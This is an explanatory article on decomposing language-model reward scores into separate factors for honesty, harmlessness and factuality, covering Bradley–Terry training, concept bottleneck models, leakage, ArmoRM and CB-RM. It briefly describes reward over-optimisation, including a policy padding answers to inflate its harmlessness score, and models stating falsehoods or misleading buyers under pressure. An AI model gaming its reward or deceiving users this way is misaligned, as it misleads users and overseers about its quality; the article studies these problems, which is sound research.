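# Separate, reusable reward factors for honesty, harmlessness and factuality in language-model alignment

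## What a reward model is, and what it means to split its score

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers of chat assistants use the scores to train a second model, called the policy, which is the language model that people will talk to. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

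The usual reward model returns a single number with no explanation. Several research groups have proposed replacing that number with reward factors, which are parts of the reward that can be read separately. Each factor is meant to measure one named quality of an answer, such as honesty, harmlessness or factuality. If the factors work, a developer can inspect them, find a faulty one, change their weights, or reuse them on another model. The idea borrows from concept bottlenecks, designs that first predict the values of named concepts and then use only those values to make the final prediction.

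### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models learn from comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a team of about 40 contractors and some 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons.

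The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects these choices to scores. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the reward of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising, averaged over all pairs, the loss

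L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the chosen answer is two points ahead, the loss is about 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and the training step pushes hard to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward training as logistic regression on reward differences.

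The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change its result. A reward of 1.23 therefore means nothing by itself, and InstructGPT's developers had to set a zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. The annotators' choices are also noisy, and InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

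The scoring machinery is simple. A reward model is normally a language model without its word-predicting output. It reads the prompt and the answer and arrives, at the last token, at an internal representation h, a vector that typically has thousands of entries. A head, meaning a small output layer, turns h into the score:

r = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

The vector w holds the head's learned weights. It is also a direction in the model's representation space, and the reward measures how far an answer's representation h extends along it. Training adjusts both w and the underlying language model, so h also changes in ways that help predict the annotators' choices.

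Developers use the finished score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own weights change so that high-scoring answers become more likely, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the known solution to this second problem:

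π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π* the ideal trained one, y an answer and β the strength of the penalty. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, the trained policy therefore almost always chooses the answer with slightly higher reward, even when nobody intended to reward the difference. This is how over-optimisation arises, where the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

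### What one number hides

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to the question of what mitochondria do. One correctly says in a line that they produce the cell's energy. The other is long, technical and wrong. A public reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scores the short answer 1.23 and the long one −0.92. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a 90% chance that a person prefers the short answer. The ranking is right, but the scores don't show whether the short answer scored higher because it is correct or because it is brief. If brevity was the reason, a policy trained on this reward will learn to be brief and will keep making errors.

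Looking at more scores doesn't necessarily reveal the reasons behind them. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* gives an example in which a public reward model scored a sentence as each word was added. "I love to" got 2.174, "I love to walk" got −0.385, and "I love to walk the dog" got 2.305. Some of this variation is probably an artefact, because the standard training method applies the loss only at the final token of a complete answer, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes, so nobody had trained the model to score fragments. But a developer who sees such a jump has no way to tell whether it is an artefact or has a meaningful reason behind it.

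Now suppose the reward came in three parts.

| | Honesty | Harmlessness | Factuality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The totals are equal, so a single-number reward model would rate these answers the same, even though A is candid and risky and B is safe and evasive. A developer who can see the separate scores can decide which matters more for the product. Doubling the weight on harmlessness gives A 2.5 and B 3.0, and the predicted preference for B rises from 50% to 62%. Doubling the weight on honesty instead gives A 3.0 and B 2.6, and the predicted preference for A rises to 60%. A developer who has only the total of 2.1 can't make either adjustment.

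If developers fit each factor to comparisons, each factor's scores have their own arbitrary zero. Readers can then compare A with B down a column of such a table, but they cannot conclude from A's row that A is more honest than it is factual.

In terms of the machinery, splitting the score means giving the reward model several heads, each with its own direction, that all read the same h:

r = w_hon·h + w_harm·h + w_fact·h = (w_hon + w_harm + w_fact)·h.

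The right-hand side is again one direction, so with fixed weights, three linear heads can express nothing more than one head could. The only gain is being able to read and adjust the parts. But w can be written as a sum of three vectors in infinitely many ways, and a record of which answers people preferred is not enough to identify the sum whose parts are honesty, harmlessness and factuality. Identifying it also requires labels for each quality, the annotators' stated reasons, or assumptions about how the qualities are arranged in h.

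There is some evidence that h contains information about separate qualities. Huo and colleagues froze existing reward models and trained a small classifier on h to recognise one quality at a time. For FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier told harmful answers from harmless ones 83.2% of the time and correct answers from incorrect ones 69.8% of the time. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model of the same family and size, the figures were 77.1% and 61.8%. Much of the information seems to be there before any reward training, and there is less of it about correctness than about harm. However, a classifier can detect a quality in h even if the head's w gives it no weight, so these results don't show that the score depends on it.

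### Three qualities that come apart

Honesty concerns whether the model says what it believes, factuality whether what it says is true, and harmlessness what the answer may cause. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a system as honest if it believes every statement it makes, and as truthful (its term for factual) if every statement it makes is true. It calls a system undeluded if everything the system believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but a truthful system need not be honest.

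People disagree about whether language models have beliefs in any rich sense, so experimenters use a working definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a neutral question without pressure to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently.

If a model learned the wrong year for a treaty from its training data and gives that year however the question is phrased, an essay in which it repeats the year is honest on this point but not factual. A statement can also be true but dishonest, as when a model that "believes" a product has a defect denies it in a sales pitch, and the product turns out to be fine. Accurate instructions for building a bomb can be honest and factual but still harmful.

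True but misleading statements are hard to classify. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has been in an accident, and an assistant with the crash report in its files replies that the car passed its inspection last month. The reply is true and the assistant believes it, so it counts as factual and, in the narrow sense, honest. The buyer still leaves with a false belief and may overpay, which falls under harmlessness. *Truthful AI* leaves such replies outside its narrow standard because a broader one would be too vague to enforce, and Ren and colleagues likewise test only for outright falsehoods.

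Other papers define honesty differently. The practice of naming these qualities goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. Its definition of "honest" covers accuracy, well-calibrated confidence and the avoidance of deception, so it includes factuality, and the car reply would not meet it. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects several more definitions. Two factors labelled "honesty" may therefore measure different things, depending on what the annotators were asked to mark.

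Of the three, only factuality comes close to being checkable from the text alone, because a checker needs only the answer and a good reference source, not information about the model that wrote it. But factuality is a poor target on its own. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful under the rules of *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common misconceptions.

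Judging honesty requires evidence of what the model believes, which the answer doesn't contain. InstructGPT's developers concluded that they couldn't infer their model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. Interpretability tools sometimes reveal what a model assesses to be true, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), but where they don't, honesty has no operational definition. Harmlessness depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it. InstructGPT's annotators at first marked answers as "potentially harmful", but the developers dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how the answers would be used. The developers replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains violent content or denigrates a protected class.

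This matters for reward factors because a standard reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, not the policy's beliefs or the answer's consequences. An honesty head on such a model can learn the wording that tends to go with honest answers, or it can learn factuality. To judge honesty better than that, it needs information from the policy itself.

### Four tests for a reward factor

Giving a head a name is cheap. Four questions decide whether the name is deserved and whether the factor is of any use.

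1. Does the factor measure what its name says? Ren and colleagues complain that many supposed honesty benchmarks in fact measure accuracy, so that a model looks more honest merely by knowing more. A factor can go wrong in the same way. If fact-checkers supply the labels for "honesty", the result is a factuality factor under another name.

2. Can it move without the others? The qualities themselves can. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty under pressure. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, GPT-5 came first on factuality and last on honesty, although the two scores rose together weakly across all the models tested. It doesn't follow that heads reading one shared h will separate as well. Bhalla and colleagues show that a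 reward breaks up into one additive term per concept if the concepts are statistically independent, and in real preference data they often won't be.

3. Does it work on new tasks or models? InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of unfamiliar annotators 69.6% of the time. That is a small loss, but new people judging the same kind of prompt is a mild version of the test. A new subject is harder, and so is a new policy with a different style. Moving a head to another reward model is harder still, since w refers to the coordinates of one particular h.

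4. Does changing it have the predicted effect? Setting or changing a factor's score or weight by hand, and then watching the output, is called an intervention. Bhalla and colleagues subtract a concept's score from the reward, r′ = r − λs, where s is the score and λ the strength of the correction, and then check whether the trained policy shows less of the concept. They planted traits such as overconfidence in a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's training data, and the subtraction reduced them substantially, though by amounts that varied with the trait. A factor can predict its quality well and still fail here, if the rest of the reward carries the same information by another path.

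## Concept bottleneck models and the problem of leakage

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which a quality can affect the final score only through the concept that represents it. Researchers have tested this design mostly on images, so the mechanism carries over to reward models but the measured results do not.

### From input to concepts to label

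The design consists of two functions. The first, g, turns an input x into k concept scores. The second, f, turns those scores into a predicted label:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on two tasks. In one, x is a knee X-ray, the ten concepts are clinical signs such as bone spurs, and the label is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. In the other, x is a photograph of a bird, the 112 concepts are yes-or-no attributes such as "has a red wing", and the label is one of 200 species. In a reward model, x would be a prompt with an answer, the concepts would be honesty, harmlessness and factuality, and ŷ would be the reward. About the simplest choice of f would be to add the three concept scores.

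Training requires examples that carry both the true concept values c and the true label y. Write L_C for the error on the concepts and L_Y for the error on the label. There are three ways to fit the two functions:

- Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). During training f receives only true concept values, though in use it will receive predicted ones.
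- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to its output by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c), where λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the label.

| Training | X-ray error (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
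| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the X-rays. Joint training, the only scheme that can adjust the concepts to help predict the label, recovered most of the loss.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck protects against spurious features. They trained models on images that placed each bird species against its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Many species share concepts such as wing colour, so the concept predictor g is trained on each concept against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any of them. Koh and colleagues note that this benefit depends on the choice of concepts, and they wouldn't expect an arbitrary set to help.

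### Correcting a concept by hand

The design's main appeal is that a person can overrule the concepts it predicts. In a simple example, f computes severity as 0.4 × spurs + 0.6 × narrowing.

1. The model processes an X-ray, and g gives spurs = 2 and narrowing = 1.
2. From these values f computes a severity of 1.4.
3. A radiologist looks at the image and sees that the supposed spur is an artefact. She sets spurs to 0 and leaves narrowing alone.
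4. The model runs f again on the edited values, without running g, and the severity falls to 0.6.

In the real X-ray experiment, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once every concept was correct, because its f had been trained on true concept values. It did slightly worse than the other schemes without any corrections.

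When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in training on the X-rays (λ = 0.01), replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, which was a warning sign.

Intervening on a concept also requires choosing a value for it. If g produces unbounded scores, there is no obvious number for "true", so for the bird task Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data. Reward heads also produce unbounded scores, so anyone who edits a score by hand must make the same arbitrary choice.

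### Why a score can carry more than its name

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates leakage with a model that classifies pictures of cats and dogs using two concepts, fur and tail. Both animals have fur and a tail, so these concepts can't distinguish them. But the concept predictor g outputs probabilities rather than yes or no, so it can give fur a slightly higher probability than tail for a cat and a slightly lower one for a dog. The label predictor f then compares the two probabilities to identify the animal. Joint training encourages this leakage because the small distortion barely raises the concept error and greatly reduces the label error.

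When Havasi and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with joint training and λ = 0.01, the model identified the correct species in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of them. Getting every concept right is a harsh standard, but a sequentially trained model met it in 46.1% of photographs.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for the extra information by training X-ray models with a single concept each and comparing them with predictors that received the concept's true value. A model that used only the concept should not beat a predictor given its true value. However, the jointly trained models had lower errors, between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictors. Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each concept in the bird models, and the map for "wing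 pattern" covered the entire bird. They suspect that the mapping tools may be partly responsible for this result, so the single-concept test is the stronger evidence.

An obvious response is to train g without access to the label. Margeloiu and colleagues thought this largely worked, although in their results sequential training still slightly beat the true concept for nine of the ten concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it doesn't prevent leakage. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining image. They then froze g and trained f to predict from the two probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept values contain no information about that, so accuracy should have been 50%,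 but it was 69%.

Leakage occurs because a concept's predicted probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. A handwritten 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the score for "is a 4" can be higher for the 9, even though the correct answer is no for both. Any graded score therefore contains some information about where an input lies among the others. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage with concepts defined by random boundaries through the data, and it increased as they added more of these concepts.

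### A harmlessness score that also measures length

The same thing could happen in a reward model. Suppose annotators label answers as harmless or harmful, and suppose that they also tend to prefer longer answers, which no named concept covers. Joint training might then arrive at these harmlessness scores:

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Harmful | 0.2 | 0.1 |

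A cut-off of 0.5 on the harmlessness score separates harmful from harmless answers perfectly, so a check of concept accuracy reveals no problem. But suppose a long harmless answer scores 0.9, a short one scores 0.8, and the reward is ten times the score. The rewards are then 9 and 8, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the long answer. The model attributes this preference to harmlessness, although it has nothing to do with harm. Doubling the weight on harmlessness raises the figure to 88%. A policy trained on the original reward can gain a point on each harmless answer by padding it, and its harmlessness will appear to improve.

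Now a reviewer confirms that both answers are harmless and sets both scores to 1. Both rewards become 10, and the predicted preference for the longer answer drops to 50%. If people actually choose the longer answer 73% of the time, a correct intervention has made the model's prediction less accurate. If the reviewer corrects only the short answer, its reward is 10 and the longer answer's is 9, so the model predicts that people will choose the short answer 73% of the time.

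The simplest of three ways to detect this leak is to round the scores to 0 and 1 and see whether f gets worse. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this comparison on artificial data whose concepts were designed to be useless. Accuracy was high with graded scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones. But rounding also discards legitimate information about qualities that come in degrees, such as harm, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove leakage.

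Mahinpei and colleagues instead tested purity by trying to predict each concept from the scores of the others. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. In the example, the harmlessness score identifies long answers with an AUC of 0.75, or 1 among the harmless answers alone.

The formal definitions use mutual information, I, which counts how many bits one variable reveals about another. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two. Write C_i for the true value of a concept, Ĉ_i for its score, C_j for another concept and Y for the label:

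- inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j),
- task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

If the four kinds of answer are equally common, the true harmlessness label contains 0 bits of information about length and the score contains 1 bit. Real scores are continuous, so researchers can only estimate these quantities. The purity test and the inter-concept definition also require labels for length, so a developer has to suspect that length is leaking before they can detect it. Measuring task leakage requires only the concept and the final label, but it doesn't identify what has leaked.

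### When the named concepts are not enough

Leakage gets worse when the concepts leave out something the label depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues built a small case with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that is positive if at least two are true. They included only two of the concepts in the bottleneck. If those two agree, they determine the label. If they differ, which happens half the time, the label depends on the third concept, and a model without it can only guess. This limits the AUC to 0.875, which a network given the true values of the two concepts reached. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999, and each of its two scores predicted the omitted concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

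Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score for a concept set:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

Completeness is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. In the three-concept case, the label carries one bit of information. The two named concepts supply half a bit and the input supplies nearly all the rest, so completeness is about one half. At a completeness of 1, the input adds no information about the label once the concepts are known.

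Annotators often disagree about which response is better, so even a perfect list of qualities would leave some preferences unpredictable. This noise doesn't lower the completeness score, because the denominator measures how well preferences can be predicted from the full input, and the noise can't be predicted from that either. The score falls when something in the text sways annotators but isn't included in the set of concepts. Honesty, harmlessness and factuality don't cover relevance, tone or length, so a reward model limited to those three would either predict preferences less well or leak.

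### Remedies and what they cost

The strictest remedy is to pass only yes or no to f. On the birds, this lowered species accuracy to 79.5%, from 82.7% for the best graded model, even though the concept set was complete. Havasi and colleagues attributed the gap to g predicting each concept separately, which prevents it from expressing that fur and scales exclude each other. When they had g predict the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, species accuracy rose to 81.7%, and g got every concept right in 81.4% of photographs. On a set of hospital records, this made each pass through the training data take about seven times as long. Yes-or-no values can also leak information, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random ones can encode a good deal about simple images.

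*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a different constraint, in which an extra head predicts each concept's internal representation from that concept's true value alone. Training can penalise whatever part of the representation the head can't predict, because the concept doesn't account for that information. Like the yes-or-no approach, this doesn't add concepts that are missing from the set.

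Other designs allow for an incomplete concept set by adding a residual channel, also called a side channel. It consists of unnamed values z that can carry the missing information, so that ŷ = f(ĉ, z). *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) traces one version to the view that a bottleneck leaks because it is too narrow. A residual channel makes every prediction depend partly on values with no stated meaning. Koh and colleagues also warned that z may contain a second copy of a named concept, in which case correcting the named one changes only part of the concept's influence on the prediction. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one extra value to their two-concept model, it didn't reliably capture the missing third concept, and it sometimes contained information about the two named ones.

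Concept embeddings replace each concept's single score with a vector. The vector can hold much more information than the concept itself, which helps accuracy, but a person can't read it the way they read a number. Stochastic bottlenecks represent each concept as a probability distribution to express uncertainty about it. In one version, ProbCBM, an intervention replaces the distribution with a learned "present" or "absent" vector. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found that if g can't recognise the concept, the two vectors are nearly identical and the intervention has almost no effect.

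### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers judge leakage too harshly. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model that doesn't leak will be inaccurate and won't fully explain the label, because its concepts leave out part of the explanation. He also objects that people call leaky models "uninterpretable" without saying how they would measure that. He considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when people correct its concepts. He proposes that the residual should hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and that the information about each concept should stay in that concept's own score. To encourage this, he adds a training loss that measures the label error after every concept is set to its true value.

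Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that the two conditions aren't enough. They construct cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely, but correcting a concept raises the error by an arbitrarily large amount. This happens because f learns to interpret the residual together with g's typical mistakes. If someone corrects a mistake but leaves the residual unchanged, f receives a combination that did not occur in training.

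Another difficulty is that people will rarely correct every concept. Verghese and colleagues trained models with a residual channel on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point performed worse than it had with no corrections. Adding a second loss, which penalises any single correction that raises the error, reduced that share to 51.4%.

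The harm was common but slight. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the largest increase in error as concepts were corrected averaged 0.0054, and the second loss cut it to 0.0004. In a model trained with neither loss, correcting all the concepts raised the error by 0.0198. Results were worse with less complete concept sets.

Havasi and colleagues reported that their side channel was fully compatible with interventions. Their training method, which gave f the true concept values from the start, is the most likely explanation for the difference. Even so, their bird models with a side channel gained less from the first one or two groups of corrections than a model trained on the full set did.

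### Concepts that a machine wrote

All these experiments rely on people to supply the concepts, which is expensive. Skirzyński and colleagues tested what happens when a machine does it. Real datasets rarely reveal which concepts truly determine the label, so they generated pictures of cartoon robots of two types, with a known rule linking body parts to type. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The standard bottleneck's accuracy depended heavily on where its concepts came from:

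| Concepts | No corrections | All uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotator's list, labelled by an image-text model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

In the last two rows, correct information made the model less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. This changed none of the answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the fine gradations in the scores, which any intervention removes. The same drop appeared on two real datasets.

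The second row shows the effect of missing concepts. The annotator's list came from a sample with six types of foot, and 40% of the test robots had feet of other types. With every concept corrected, the bottleneck classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Three designs that let extra image information through, including concept embeddings and ProbCBM, did no better than the ordinary network. The embeddings contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a classifier trained on familiar feet couldn't use reliably.

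The source of the corrections also matters. A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the possible improvement and the language model's only 11%. The language model was mainly wrong about whether a robot has knees, the concept that g couldn't detect and that most needed correcting.

Concept bottleneck models can do very well when the concepts determine the label. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested models on checking Sudoku boards, using the 27 rules for rows, columns and blocks as concepts. When each model had to be 99% accurate on the boards it judged and could abstain on the rest, the bottleneck model judged 79.8% of boards and the ordinary network judged 2.6%. No comparable set of rules determines whether an answer is good, so reward models seem closer to the robots with unfamiliar feet.

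### Finding out that a concept is missing

A completeness score can show that something is missing, but not where. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions among the named concepts. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks. Travelling towards the centre of the Earth brings the traveller closer to both poles, which makes sense only with a third concept, depth. In a reward model, candour and harmlessness might oppose each other in the same way, while an unnamed quality such as tact raises both.

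To detect this, they compare directions in a network's representation space. The named concepts supply some of the directions, and a sparse autoencoder, which finds features without labels, supplies the rest. Two named concepts r and l are frustrated by an unnamed feature j if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj · S_lj),

where Z_rl is the similarity between the two named directions, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the unnamed one. If candour and harmlessness point in opposing ways and tact agrees with both, the left side is negative and the right side positive. The similarity isn't the plain angle between directions. It gives more weight to directions that change the prediction of an ordinary network trained on the same task, particularly in cases where that network is undecided.

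Parisini and colleagues simulated a round Earth and a flat one 50 times each. Their measure of frustration was higher on the round Earth (p = 0.0054), while plain angles showed no clear difference (p = 0.118). They also report detecting frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept rearranged the directions of the existing ones. The method finds a direction but doesn't name it, so a person still has to work out what it represents, such as tact, and collect labels for it.

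## Training named factors from labelled answers

Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022, was an early attempt to separate out part of the reward. Its developers used more than 14,000 annotated conversations to train a second reward model to detect broken rules (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). Fine-Grained RLHF (2023) also used separate reward models for different aspects of an answer. Public datasets with a rating for each attribute then let other groups train factors without collecting their own annotations. UltraFeedback (2023) contains about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 rated for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. HelpSteer2 (2024) has only about 20,000 answers, but human annotators rated them on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

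These labels limit what the factors can measure. GPT-4 rated the honesty of UltraFeedback's answers using only the text and its own knowledge, because it had no access to the beliefs of the 17 models that wrote them.

### ArmoRM: nineteen ratings and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present ArmoRM, which learns 19 factors from ratings like these, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on preference pairs, and trained small components that take its internal representation h as input.

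The first components are the heads. Eight datasets supplied about 585,000 rated answers and 19 kinds of rating, including UltraFeedback's honesty and truthfulness, verbosity from HelpSteer (the predecessor of HelpSteer2), and a yes-or-no safety label from a dataset called BeaverTails. Wang and colleagues rescaled every rating to lie between 0 and 1. Each head predicts one rating as wᵢ·h, and training minimises the squared error

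L = Σᵢ (wᵢ·h − ratingᵢ)²,

averaged over the answers and skipping any rating that an answer lacks. With h frozen, this is ordinary linear regression, and it ran on a CPU.

Ratings contain information that comparisons discard, since a comparison shows only that the second answer is better, whether the two were rated 1 and 5 or 2 and 3. Ratings also fix the zero point, so a score of 0.8 estimates a rating near the top of the scale, whereas a Bradley–Terry score of 0.8 is meaningful only relative to other scores. But scales from different datasets aren't interchangeable. HelpSteer's 200 annotators and GPT-4 followed different instructions, so Wang and colleagues used a separate head for each dataset's helpfulness ratings.

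Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, much as the harmlessness score did in the example of leakage above. Because verbosity has a head of its own, Wang and colleagues could subtract it:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity.

Each λᵢ is set so that the corrected score no longer correlates with verbosity across UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, a long answer with helpfulness 0.9 and verbosity 0.9 drops to 0.45, and a short one with helpfulness 0.7 and verbosity 0.3 drops to 0.55, so the short answer now ranks first. The correction lowers a long answer's score whether the extra length is padding or the question is hard enough to need it.

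A gating network then chooses the weights. It reads the representation of the prompt alone and outputs 19 weights gᵢ, none of them negative, which sum to 1. The final reward is

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y).

The gate is meant to weight safety heavily for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all for a maths problem. Its weights can't be negative, so it can't penalise verbosity by itself, which is why the correction for verbosity comes first.

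Wang and colleagues trained the gate on about a million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The weighted scores of two answers rarely differ by more than 1, and a gap of 1 gives only a 73% predicted chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. They therefore also trained a multiplier for the gap, starting at 100. At that value, a gap of 0.02 counts as 2, which raises the predicted chance to 88%.

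The gate's input doesn't include the answer, so a quality of the answer can affect the reward only through the 19 scores. This makes ArmoRM a kind of concept bottleneck, trained sequentially. For any single prompt, the 19 linear heads still combine into one direction in h, but that direction varies with the prompt. Leakage remains possible because a linear head can use anything in h that correlates with its rating, and h comes from a model already trained to predict preferences.

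RewardBench, a benchmark released in 2024, tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. ArmoRM scored 89.0, close to the best result at the time. The reward model it was built on scored 83.6, and one with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Compared with its base model, ArmoRM improved from 65.1 to 76.8 on hard chat questions and from 86.4 to 97.3 on reasoning, but fell from 99.4 to 96.9 on ordinary chat. Some of the overall gain may come from the million preference pairs used to train the gate, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the factors. RewardBench tests only the final score, but later audits examined whether the honesty head measures honesty.

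### Buying fewer concept labels

In a workshop paper, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) object that some of ArmoRM's factors nearly duplicate each other, that each dataset covers only a few of them, and that the underlying model had already trained on the same preference data. They add that Wang and colleagues did not evaluate the individual factors.

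Their alternative is the Concept Bottleneck Reward Model (CB-RM). It has the same outline as ArmoRM, with weights that depend on the prompt and concept scores that depend on the prompt and the answer:

r(x, y) = g(x)·f(x, y) = Σₖ gₖ(x) · fₖ(x, y).

The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair was better on each concept, so every pair could have all ten labels from the same source.

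As in a stochastic bottleneck, each concept score is a distribution, here a Gaussian. Suppose answer A has a mean honesty of 0.9, answer B has 0.6, and both variances are 0.02. The difference then has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, so under the model, the chance that B is the more honest answer is about 7%. Laguna and colleagues train the concept scores and the weights jointly, counting concept errors and preference errors equally.

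Labelling every pair on ten concepts is expensive, so the paper's main contribution is a rule for choosing which labels to buy. For a given pair and concept, let p be the predicted probability that the second answer is better. The model's parameters are uncertain, so p varies across plausible versions of the model. The expected information gain from buying the label is

EIG = H(E[p]) − E[H(p)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over those versions. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would make the gain negative.)

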